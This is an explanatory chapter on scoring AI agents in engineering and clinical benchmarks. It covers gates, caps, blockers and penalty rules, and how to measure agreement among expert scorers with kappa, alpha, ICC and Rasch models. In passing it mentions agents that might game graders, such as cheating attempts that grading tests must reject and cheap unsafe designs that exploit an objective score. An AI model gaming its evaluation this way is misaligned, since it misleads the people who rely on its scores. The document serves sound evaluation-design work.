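A designer doesn't have to choose one rule for every fault. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine three of them to score AI agents on 100 software engineering tasks. Each task has weighted criteria, and some also have gates or "blockers", which are criteria that trigger a cap. The score follows these steps:

1. If the agent's change to the software fails any gate, it scores 0.
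2. If it passes the gates but fails a blocker, it scores the weighted sum or the cap, whichever is lower.
3. Otherwise, it scores the weighted sum.

The gates cover conditions that the software's maintainers would not trade for anything else, such as leaving its existing tests untouched. The blockers cover essential properties whose absence should stop a change from scoring well, though the rest of the work may still have value. The steering rubric could treat an understated ASIL as a gate failure and an unreported conflict between the documents as a blocker failure.

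Subtracting points is a weaker safeguard, because other points can offset the deduction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which deals with rubrics for training models, instead gives each dimension a "failure clause", a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the whole dimension count as unmet. In the steering task, a failure clause for understated ratings would reduce B's accuracy mark to 0 and its total to 0.60. B would still keep full credit for the other three dimensions, because the dimension scores are added together. The clinical benchmark *GAPS* (2025) subtracts penalties for lesser faults but sets the whole score to zero for any critical error.

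### Physical-Engineering's Last Exam

In October 2026, Han and colleagues at Google published Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), which applies several of these rules to building and infrastructure design. Its 85 tasks cover electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering. An AI agent receives a project folder with an average of 61 files, including drawings, spreadsheets and superseded documents, and must produce the files an engineer would issue.

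Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one, the agent has to check a cost estimate against drainage drawings and put the corrected figures in a memo. The engineers also wrote the rubrics, which average 21.4 yes-or-no criteria per task. A figure that the job depends on might have a weight of 10, while a point of presentation might have a weight of 1. The score is a weighted sum, and no single error automatically fails the task.

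Engineers and AI agents write the other 41 tasks together. An engineer writes a brief, and an AI agent finds real engineering documents, assembles the project folder and writes a grading program with a reference solution. A second agent then attempts the task, usually three times. If its average score is too high, the first agent makes the task harder. Finally, engineers check the result and may add difficulties.

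Most co-authored tasks ask for a design that is both compliant and good, for example the cheapest cable layout that meets the electrical code. The grading program checks about 30 constraints per task. Hard constraints concern safety and feasibility, while soft ones concern documentation and conventions. The score for each item in the agent's output is

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

The symbols have these meanings:

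- **p** is the share of all constraints, hard and soft, that the design meets.
- **G** is the gate. It is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise.
- **O′** is the objective score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the design is than a simple compliant one.

When the objective is cost, the program first calculates O, the lowest possible cost of a compliant design divided by the cost of the agent's design. (The lowest possible cost is a proven lower bound, which no compliant design can beat.) It does the same for a simple design that complies but that nobody has optimized, which gives O_naive. Then

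O′ = (O − O_naive) ÷ (1 − O_naive)

with any result below 0 raised to 0. If a task has no simple design for comparison, O_naive is 0.

Suppose the lower bound for a cable layout is $80,000, the simple design costs $160,000 and the agent's design costs $100,000. O is 0.8, O_naive is 0.5, and O′ is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. If the agent's design meets 27 of 30 constraints and misses only soft ones, its score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.72. If one of the three missed constraints is hard, perhaps because a cable is too thin for its current, G becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.36.

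| Design | p | G | O′ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's design, three soft constraints missed | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Agent's design, one hard and two soft constraints missed | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Simple design, no constraints missed | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Simple design, six soft constraints missed | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |

Han and colleagues include the gate because an agent could otherwise earn a high objective score with a cheap but unsafe design. The gate prevents this but does not remove the credit from p. In the table, the design with the undersized cable scores higher than a safe design with poor documentation.

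Averaging can hide a dangerous error too, because a task's score is the mean over the items in its output. If nine of ten items score 0.72 and the tenth, which is unsafe, scores 0.36, the task scores 0.68. Anyone using these scores to judge safety would also need to know how many items failed the gate.

Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses, the software through which a model opens files and runs tools. The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, averaged 50.6 per cent over three runs of each task and cost about $17 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3 per cent for about $9. The best combination scored 69.9 per cent on civil engineering but only 40.5 per cent on mechanical engineering.

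On co-authored tasks, the items it produced met 91 per cent of their constraints on average, but only 41.3 per cent met every hard constraint. Both figures can be true because small chances of failure add up across constraints. A design with an independent 91 per cent chance of meeting each of nine hard constraints would meet all nine only 43 per cent of the time. The average share of constraints met is therefore a poor guide to how many designs are safe to build.

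The ungated part of the formula also supplies most of the score. When 91 per cent of constraints are met, p contributes about 36 points, and the combination averaged 48.0 per cent on co-authored tasks. The comparison is rough because four of the 41 tasks use different rules. Two of these require the agent to route pipes and cables through an equipment hall, and the score is zero if two objects collide or a row of equipment has no supply. The other two require a site design, and the score is capped at 50 per cent if the design is infeasible.

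### Checking validity before performance

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate. Its 26 tasks mostly involve chips that guide and process light, such as one that separates four wavelengths into different channels while using little heater power. The agent has to find its own design in 16 tasks and rebuild a device from a published paper in the other 10.

The grading software first checks whether the design is valid, which includes checking its geometry, its connections, and its compliance with fabrication rules and operating limits. A circuit may go through about 50 such checks. If it fails a required one, it gets no performance score and counts as zero in the average. In PLE, by contrast, a design that met 49 of 50 constraints but violated a hard one would still get 0.39.

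A valid design gets a performance score of

S = 1 ÷ (1 + J ÷ c)

where J combines the quantities that the agent should minimize and c is a reference value. A design that matches the reference scores 0.5, and a better one scores more. Momeni and colleagues also count how many designs pass, which requires a valid design that reaches at least 95 per cent of every performance target. Three of the eleven combinations of model and harness tied for the most passes:

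| Model | Valid designs on the 16 open-ended tasks | Passes on all 26 tasks | Mean score on all 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.397 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14 | 5 | 0.395 |

GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for every open-ended task, but only two of the 16 met their targets. Passing the gate shows that a design obeys the rules, but it is little evidence that the design works well enough to use.

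The separate counts also help explain changes in the average. When Momeni and colleagues gave GLM 5.3 Flash more time and more test runs, its mean score on the open-ended tasks rose from 0.098 to 0.150, and its valid designs increased from three to six. But the total score divided by the number of valid designs fell from about 0.52 to 0.40, so the mean rose because more designs passed the gate, not because the typical valid design was better.

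### Two caps in a medical rubric

Clegg and colleagues at the University of York combine caps on two levels in an illustrative rubric for checking risk assessments before surgery. An AI agent acting as the anaesthetist writes a risk brief from the patient's record. Specialist agents, such as a cardiologist, write their own briefs from the same record. A model judge then compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and scores their agreement from 0 to 100.

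The rubric has five dimensions, each with a sub-score from 0 to 1. "Critical items" covers a short list of safety rules, such as delaying surgery if the patient's potassium is dangerously high. If the record supports such a rule and the anaesthetist's brief leaves it out, the sub-score for critical items can't exceed 0.40. With more than one major omission, the limit is 0.20. This is the calculation for a brief with one major omission and full marks for everything else:

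| Dimension | Weight | Sub-score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the specialist's risks | 30 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Critical items | 30 | 0.40 | 12 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Order of priority | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Match on monitoring and action | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **82** |

A total of 82 falls in the "medium" band, which runs from 70 to 89, although the omission could kill the patient. The missing item would also lower the coverage score, but if it were one of ten risks, the total would be 79, still medium. Two major omissions with full marks elsewhere would give 76. Capping a sub-score limits the credit within one dimension, but high scores in the other four can still make up for the lost credit.

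The York rubric therefore has a second cap, which limits the total to 69 after any major omission and flags the case for human review. The cap works because 69 is just below a band boundary, so the brief is rated "low" at best, and the band affects what happens next. A cap of 75 would lower the score without changing the band.

Clegg and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard fails if the anaesthetist and specialist agents both overlook the same risk, because their briefs then agree and no cap applies. If neither mentions a patient's past bleomycin treatment, for example, the agreement score could be high and the anaesthetist might give too much oxygen. The steering rubric can fail in the same way if the engineer who writes the reference answer overlooks a hazard that the model also omits.

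Clegg and colleagues also question whether a model judge told to apply a formula actually calculates it. The judge might estimate the coverage score, or fail to recognise a medical abbreviation as a match. They want an external tool or program to do the arithmetic so that an assessor can trace it. Caps and gates are particularly easy to code, provided the judge supplies only the verdict on each criterion. Clegg and colleagues use the York example to discuss design choices and give no error rates for it.

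### The case against gates

The most obvious objection to gates is that they discard information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations in Chinese, uses gates for three of its six types of task. In one task, a user mentions a cat early on and much later asks for flowers for the home. A response that recommends lilies, which are toxic to cats, scores zero however good its other suggestions are. But the benchmark doesn't use gates for tasks with dozens of formatting or numerical requirements, because a gate would give a response with one mistake the same score as a response with twenty.

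Gates can also make weak models impossible to tell apart. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' software benchmark, four models earned full credit in only 1.0 to 3.8 per cent of their runs. Pass-or-fail scoring would have put them almost level, but with partial credit they scored from 32.2 to 40.0 per cent, and one was clearly ahead of the other three. In the four PLE tasks with their own rules, 726 of the agents' 1,032 runs scored zero at a gate. Those zeros don't show whether an agent left one collision in an otherwise complete model or did almost nothing right.

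Another objection is that a gate depends on an accurate and complete list of hazards. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for scoring a model's advice to operators of industrial plants. It checks each proposed action against a profile of the plant's procedures, safety limits and rules on who may do what. Misra and colleagues warn that an incomplete procedure or a wrong safety limit in the profile can produce a misleading verdict. A gate could then reject a sound action or let a dangerous one through.

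The steering gate has this problem even though it depends on a single letter. Response B gives relevant reasons for C2, an arguable choice, but the gate treats B like a response that chose C2 by mistake. A designer could set the gate at the lowest rating the experts consider defensible, but B would then pass. The argument for rejecting B is that an engineer can easily lower a rating later if the evidence supports it. The experts need to decide where to set the gate before anyone scores a response.

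Like mandatory criteria, gates magnify scorers' mistakes. If a scorer wrongly finds one accuracy error in response A, its weighted sum falls from 0.80 to 0.70. If the same mistake triggers the gate, A's score falls to 0. Overlooking a real error is more dangerous, because a scorer who misses B's understated rating would give B full marks on every dimension.

Such mistakes are likely wherever a gate depends on judgement. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests models on operational planning, four expert planners judged whether model-written briefs met the items in a rubric. Their average agreement (kappa) was only 0.43. The model judge had an F1 score of 0.82 for finding failed items, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. *MA-Bench* doesn't use these items as gates, so an error changes the score only slightly, but the same error in a gate could decide the result.

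The designer can reduce this risk by reserving gates for faults that software can check. Software can compare the ASIL in a labelled field with the reference without any judgement, and both A and B label that field. The fault "relies on a safeguard that may fail" is harder to check and might work better as a trigger for human review. Vrdoljak and colleagues also test their grading with known examples. The reference solution must get full marks, and an unchanged copy of the software must get zero. For some tasks, they add valid alternatives that must pass or attempts to cheat that must fail. A steering gate needs similar tests, including a correct response with unusual wording and a polished one with an understated rating.

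Human review can correct false alarms with modest effort. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazard ratings are dangerously low, and a scorer rejects 80 of them along with 45 sound ones. More than a third of the rejections are wrong, but an engineer can find those mistakes by rereading 125 responses instead of 1,000. The 20 dangerous ratings that passed are a bigger problem, because nobody will look at them again unless the engineer also checks a sample of the passes.

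### Reporting the gate beside the marks

Much of the case against gates concerns what happens to the other marks after a failure. A report can give the gate result and still show every mark:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: ASIL no lower than the reference | Pass | Fail: ASIL C instead of D, because controllability is C2 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 4 |
| Complex cases | 3 | 4 |
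| Structure | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 0.80 | None |

This report distinguishes B from a response that fails the gate and does everything else badly. An engineer who reviews every rating might prefer B as a draft, because changing the controllability class, the ASIL and one argument takes less work than restructuring A. A company sending ratings straight into a database would have to reject B. The report also states why B failed, so an expert who thinks C2 is right can challenge the result.

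Misra and colleagues recommend this kind of report for industrial advice. Their framework's five gates cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the understanding of the hazard, the authority to act and the physical consequences. A proposed action that fails any gate gets no total score, but the report still lists the first gate it failed and every failed check. This matters because a model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and then propose an action the operator has no authority to take.

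Leaving out the total, as Misra and colleagues do, keeps unsafe actions off the scale used to rank acceptable ones. But the failures then drop out of any average of the remaining scores. If one model passes the gate on all ten hazards and averages 0.80, while another passes on only five and averages 0.90 on those, the second looks better. Counting failures as zero reverses the order, with 0.80 against 0.45, but then a reader can't tell whether a low average comes from frequent failures or from low scores on the responses that passed. Reporting the pass rate beside the average for the responses that passed avoids both problems.

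Maloo reports that on *KWBench*, the benchmark of professional work with mandatory criteria, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met those criteria on 27.9 per cent of tasks and averaged 82.6 per cent on the tasks it passed. Its overall average, with failures counted as zero, was 22.6 per cent. Among the 12 models with the most passes, the average on passed tasks ranged only from 71.7 to 84.1 per cent, so most of the difference in their overall averages came from how often they passed.

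For tasks with many requirements, Ye and colleagues report both a weighted score that gives partial credit and the share of responses that meet every requirement. They use the weighted score to rank and diagnose models, and the stricter measure to show how often someone could use a response without correcting it. GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, met every requirement in only 41.1 per cent of its responses.

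A separate safety score can still mislead if it is an average. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives no points for any item on which a model makes a safety-critical error. It also reports a safety score, which is 1 minus the share of all available penalty points that the model incurred. Suppose a test has ten items and each lists one dangerous error worth 10 penalty points. A model that makes two of these errors scores 0.80 for safety. If each item instead lists five such errors, a model that makes the same two scores 0.96. The report should therefore also give the number of responses that contain a dangerous error, which is two in both cases.

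## Scoring by experts and measuring how far they agree

If a scorer marks a gate wrongly, a good response can fail or a dangerous one can pass. To estimate how often this might happen, a designer needs at least two experts to score the same responses independently, and an agreement statistic that suits the kind of scores they give.

### A procedure for scoring

For the steering task, the scoring could run as follows:

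1. Choose engineers who have rated steering hazards under ISO 26262 themselves.
2. Remove the models' names from the responses, and put the responses in a different random order for each engineer.
3. Have the engineers mark the same few practice responses, compare their reasons and clarify any anchor they read differently. Leave these responses out of the results.
4. Have them mark the remaining responses without discussing them or seeing each other's marks.
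5. Save the marks and calculate the agreement before anyone settles the differences.
6. Near the end, give each engineer some of the early responses again, without the original marks.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, shows why it matters who does the scoring. Nine people with varied and limited specialist experience answered questions from it. On average, two of them chose the same answer only 55.4 per cent of the time. All nine got the same 12 questions wrong, although all 12 were labelled "entry-level". For five of the 12, at least three-quarters of the 29 language models tested answered correctly. A panel like this could not reliably mark the models' answers.

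Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing their marks. In *FUSE* (2026), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, the experts' sheets also left out a model judge's scores, since seeing them might have influenced the experts' own scores.

Practice lets scorers settle borderline cases in advance, as Wu and colleagues had SAFARI's reviewers do for controllability, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rated conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. After several rounds of practice, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.45 to 0.64.

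Only the marks experts give before any discussion show how far they agreed independently. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes how staff at a UK radiotherapy centre rated 34 ways that lung treatment could go wrong. For half of these, individual ratings of severity, frequency or detectability were more than 5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The team then met and agreed on final scores, which do not show how much the staff had disagreed.

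When two experts' marks differ, a third engineer can read both sets of reasons and decide. Averaging the marks at this stage is a poor substitute, because a 2 and a 4 would give a 3 even though neither expert thought the response met the anchor for 3.

The repeated responses in the last step are meant to catch drift, a gradual change in a scorer's standard. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight reports on AI safety, seven of them in one evening. Schipper copied out the rubric word for word and wrote a sentence to justify each project's scores, then found that the average presentation score had risen from 2.50 for the first four reports to 3.25 for the last four, on a five-point scale.

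The later reports might have been better written, so Schipper reread the first four and concluded that two of the marks had been too harsh. Giving the scorer the same response twice is a clearer test, because any change in the mark must then come from the scorer.

*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that evaluators also add, split and revise criteria as they see more outputs. If scorers change an anchor partway through, they need to rescore the earlier responses under the new wording.

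### When errors are rare

Percentage agreement is the share of responses to which two scorers give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it can look high when the experts agree on almost nothing important. Suppose two experts check 100 responses for critical errors, with these results:

| | Expert 2 flags an error | Expert 2 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 flags an error | 2 | 3 |
| Expert 1 finds none | 3 | 92 |

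The two experts agree on 94 of the 100 responses. But each expert flags only 5 per cent of the responses, so they would often agree even if they flagged them at random. The probability that both would clear a response by chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and the probability that both would flag it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The probability that they would agree by chance is the sum of these, 0.905.

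Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With observed agreement of 0.94 and 0.905 expected by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means only the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

A third figure measures agreement on flagged responses alone. The experts raised ten flags in total, four of them on the two responses that both flagged, so agreement is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. When one expert flags a critical error, the other flags the same response only 40 per cent of the time. For a gate, this is usually the most informative of the three figures.

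Kappa depends on how common the errors are. If half the responses had errors, the same 94 per cent agreement could give a kappa of 0.88. A kappa from a test set full of planted errors is therefore a poor guide to agreement on ordinary output. Kappa is also imprecise when there are few errors. With 100 responses, a rough 95 per cent interval around a kappa of 0.37 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. Adding flawed responses makes it easier to measure how often each expert misses an error, but the designer should report the results for those responses separately.

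The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both experts missed. The estimate assumes that every flag is correct, that all errors are equally easy to find and that the experts find them independently. Expert 2 caught two of the five errors that Expert 1 found, which suggests that Expert 2 catches about 40 per cent of all errors. Since Expert 2 found five, the total would be about 12 or 13. The experts found eight different errors between them, so four or five would remain. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two shared flags, and it will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see. Even so, the 92 responses that both experts cleared may not all be safe.

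### Marks on a scale

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, whether two experts choose C2 and C3 or C1 and C3. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily, usually in proportion to the square of the distance. Suppose two experts rate the controllability of 30 hazards. Each uses C1, C2 and C3 ten times, and they disagree about eight hazards:

| Pattern | Agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
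|---|---|---|---|
| All eight disagreements are one class apart | 73% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All eight disagreements are two classes apart | 73% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Weighted kappa suits the 0-to-4 scales in the steering rubric. However, it gives every one-step gap the same weight and doesn't account for which expert gave the lower rating, so a designer should also count the disagreements that change a gate's result.

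Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of scorers, with missing marks and with several kinds of scale. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 responses above, alpha is also about 0.37. Alpha is a good choice when not every expert has time to mark every response. Fleiss' kappa, another measure for more than two scorers, was 0.40 for the nine people in *DiagnosticIQ*.

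The intraclass correlation (ICC), designed for numerical marks, estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between responses rather than from differences between scorers or random error. It has several versions, so a report needs to state which one was used. The version for absolute agreement gives a lower result if one scorer is stricter than the others, while the version for consistency ignores that difference and measures only whether scorers' marks follow the same pattern across responses.

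An ordinary (Pearson) correlation also doesn't reflect whether one rater is consistently stricter than another. If one engineer scores three responses 4, 3 and 2, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1.0 but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67.

| Statistic | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A quick check that anyone can read | Looks high when one mark is very common |
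| Cohen's kappa | Two scorers and categories such as pass or fail | Depends on how common each category is |
| Weighted kappa | Two scorers and ordered levels | Assumes how serious each gap is |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several scorers, missing marks or mixed scales | A single figure can conceal which mark causes the trouble |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical marks from several scorers | Rises when the responses differ more in quality |

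### What averaging can fix

Averaging the marks of several scorers reduces random error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average:

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one scorer and k is the number of scorers. If r is 0.60, then 60 per cent of the variation in one scorer's marks reflects real differences and 40 per cent is error. Averaging the marks of three scorers partly cancels their errors and cuts the error variance to a third, from 0.40 to about 0.13. The reliability becomes 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.13), or about 0.82. Two scorers would give 0.75 and five would give 0.88, so each extra scorer adds less than the one before.

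When experts barely agree, averaging the scores of three is not enough to make them reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts scored models' responses on mental health. For one safety factor, boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the ICC was 0.087 for a single expert and 0.223 for the average of all three, almost exactly as the formula predicts.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single expert from that of a panel's averaged marks, which allows panels of different sizes to be compared. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), experts marked methods of making materials. On whether the chosen materials were appropriate, the averaged marks of all eight experts had a reliability of 0.80, while those of the three most confident had a reliability of 0.61.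 These figures imply a reliability of about 0.33 for one expert in the full panel and 0.34 for one in the subgroup, so the full panel did better only because it averaged more marks. The paper instead suggests that a larger panel may improve agreement on straightforward criteria.

On whether a procedure was feasible, agreement was 0.70 among the three confident experts and −0.58 across the full panel. The full-panel figure corresponds to about −0.05 for a single expert, or practically no agreement. Adding experts who could not judge feasibility lowered the panel's agreement. The Spearman-Brown formula does not predict this because it assumes that all scorers are equally reliable.

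Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the scorers share. If every engineer gives half a mark too much to responses that look like finished reports, the average will be half a mark too high, however many engineers there are. Choosing scorers from different companies or checking the marks against evidence that doesn't depend on opinion may reduce the problem.

Averaging can also hide one rater's warning. *Real-time gated proton therapy* reports a failure mode and effects analysis that used the traditional multiplied scores. In one group of raters, the highest individual score was 320, but the highest average was 207. A high outlier may be a mistake, or it may come from the only rater who has seen that failure happen.

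Voting is even riskier for critical errors. Suppose three experts each catch 40 per cent of the errors, independently of one another. A rule that requires two experts to flag a response would catch only 35 per cent of the errors, fewer than one expert alone, while a rule that requires one flag would catch 78 per cent. If each expert also wrongly flags 3 per cent of sound responses, the one-flag rule would flag about 9 per cent of them. An engineer can reread the flagged responses before the gate rejects any.

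### Separating strict scorers from weak models

A low average may come from a poor model, difficult tasks or a strict scorer. In *FUSE*, three experts scored the same items out of 100, and in one set of 50 items their averages were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement was still 0.912, because the 11-point gap between scorers was small compared with the differences in quality between items. But if the pass mark were 60, two of the experts' averages would pass and the third would fail.

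Generalizability theory is used to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from the models, the tasks, the scorers and the interactions between them. An interaction occurs when, for example, a model does unusually well on one task or a scorer is unusually generous to one model. In the usual design, every model attempts every task and every scorer marks every response.

These estimates show how to improve the test. Suppose the variance due to real differences between models is 0.20. Differences in how models do on particular tasks add 0.60, scorers' leanings towards particular models add 0.05 and everything else adds 0.40. When ranking the models, the error in each one's average is

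0.60 ÷ tasks + 0.05 ÷ scorers + 0.40 ÷ (tasks × scorers)

The reliability of the ranking is 0.20 divided by the sum of 0.20 and this error:

| Tasks | Scorers | Marks per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.75 |

In this example, doubling the number of tasks helps more than doubling the number of scorers, although both require the same number of marks. Strict scorers don't affect the ranking here, because they mark every model, but they do affect whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark. The error for that decision must therefore also include overall differences in scorers' strictness and in task difficulty.

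The many-facet Rasch model goes further by estimating a value for each model, task and scorer, all on the same scale. It predicts the odds that a response gets a given mark instead of the one below:

log(odds of the higher mark) = quality − difficulty − severity − step

Each AI model has a quality value, each task a difficulty value and each scorer a severity value. The step value allows some levels to be harder to reach than others. Suppose quality is 1.0, difficulty is 0.5 and the step value is 0. A lenient scorer with a severity of −0.5 gives log odds of 1.0, or a 73 per cent chance of the higher of the two marks. A strict scorer with a severity of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, or a 50 per cent chance. The analysis can therefore adjust a model's result if it had stricter scorers.

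The adjustment requires engineers to mark some of the same responses, so that their marks can be compared. If one engineer marks only model X and another marks only model Y, no analysis can separate the engineers' strictness from the models' quality.

Rasch analysis also assumes that a scorer's severity stays the same across tasks and over time. Drift breaks this assumption, and so does an engineer who is strict only about controllability. The software can help find such cases by reporting marks that fit the model badly, but it can't determine which scorer has the right standard. If the strict engineer is the only one who has noticed a real danger, correcting for severity will remove a justified low mark.

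### Expert scores in engineering studies

In *Traceable Knowledge Graph Reasoning Enables LLM-Assisted Decision Support for Industrial VOCs*, Su, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a system for the steel industry that uses information from 382 papers to answer questions about volatile organic compounds (VOCs), a group of air pollutants. Four experts independently marked its answers to 100 questions without knowing the source of the answers. They gave 2 for a correct, traceable and useful answer, 1 for a largely correct answer that lacked depth or details, and 0 for an answer with a clear factual error or major fault in logic.

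The 400 marks consisted of 284 twos, 107 ones and 9 zeros, for an average of 1.69. Correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. If those figures are treated as the reliability of one expert, the average of all four would have a reliability between 0.84 and 0.93, which is good enough to compare typical answers.

The correlations are much weaker evidence about serious errors, because they mostly reflect the choice between 1 and 2. Two of the four experts gave no zeros, so all nine zeros came from the other two. The whole panel therefore never agreed that an answer was seriously wrong. Either two experts were too strict or the other two missed every serious error, and the correlations can't show which.

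Su and colleagues also report a precision of 96.93 per cent, which is the number of twos divided by the combined number of twos and zeros, leaving out the 107 ones. Only 71 per cent of the marks were twos, which is a better guide to how often an engineer could use an answer as it stands.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) shows the disagreement more clearly. The paper's AI system investigates software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. It reads a short incident report and a recording from the truck, then proposes three possible causes. Two engineers who could see the actual software fix scored the proposals for 12 past incidents from 1 to 5. A 4 meant that the proposal would lead to a fix in the right place. The engineers worked independently, used the same score definitions and did not know how the system had ranked its proposals.

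One engineer gave at least one proposal a 4 or 5 in nine of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in only four. If only one of them had scored the proposals, the study would have reported a success rate of either 75 or 33 per cent, and readers would not have known how much the rate depended on the scorer. The engineers agreed in seven of the 12 incidents on whether the system had solved the problem, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Krippendorff's alpha for the individual marks was 0.33.

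Seegers and colleagues attribute the gap to strictness. The stricter engineer accepted nothing that the other rejected and gave marks 0.47 lower on average. But strictness can't fully explain the gap. The engineers gave different marks to 69 per cent of the proposals, so the average gap would have been at least 0.69 if the stricter engineer had never given the higher mark. The stricter engineer must therefore have marked some proposals higher than the other did, and adjusting for strictness would not remove those disagreements.

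The rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. A proposal earned a 3 if it named the right subsystem or a contributing factor, but not the defect itself. To earn a 4, it had to identify the defect, but its explanation of how the defect caused the failure could be partly wrong. In one incident, restarting a truck briefly disabled its rollover protection. The system's top proposal pointed to the right function in the code, but one engineer gave it a 4 and the other a 3. An example of a partly wrong explanation that still earns a 4 might have brought the marks closer together.

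Studies of AI-written safety analyses often report less about agreement. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote parts of a System-Theoretic Process Analysis for an aircraft's wheel brakes. People familiar with the method labelled 39 of 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 loss scenarios "correct and useful". The paper gives no figure for agreement between the annotators.

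High agreement would not have made the labels correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues count a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't pertain to the system or its environment. They were analysing a wheel brake system, but the prompt included some hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. One was about a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The annotators labelled all 22 correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that a scenario need not involve a specific control action, but their criterion still requires it to pertain to the system or its environment.

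In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write worksheets for a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a plant diagram and considers deviations such as high pressure or no flow. The worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to an expert's version, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid.

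In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), experts on a portable water production system reviewed an AI-written study for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. *CAMB* (2025) uses a simpler scale for fault trees in aircraft maintenance. The model fills in the tree one level at a time, and people compare each answer with the reference, giving 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a complete match.

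Written comments can be more useful than marks at an early stage. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 analyse how operators might fail to handle a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. Two experts in the analysis method annotated the result. They found technically sound details but also missing steps, terms from other methods and two operator failures that should have been grouped together. The experts gave no scores from which to calculate agreement, but a rubric designer could turn each comment into a criterion, such as "The response analyses the operators' tasks before it identifies how each could fail".

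### How far analysts agree on the same hazard

Model scores depend on reference answers, so it matters whether human analysts agree on those answers. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, tested this with 12 automotive engineers, eight of them functional-safety specialists who had taken part in international discussions of ISO 26262. The engineers worked in groups of four over four rounds, rating two hazards of a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. Some changed groups after the first and third rounds. Before the third round, the engineers received written rules for rating severity and controllability.

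| Round | Written rules | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Three different ratings, from ASIL A to C | Three different ratings, from QM to ASIL B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| 4 | Yes | Three different ratings | A, A and A |

The rules did not produce agreement immediately. In the second round, one group decided that driving into a pedestrian needed no special safety measures, while the other two chose the second-highest safety level. All three groups eventually gave the braking hazard the same ASIL, but two had rated its severity S1 and the other S2. Their different combinations of classes happened to produce the same result, so an agreement statistic based on the ASIL alone would have been misleading.

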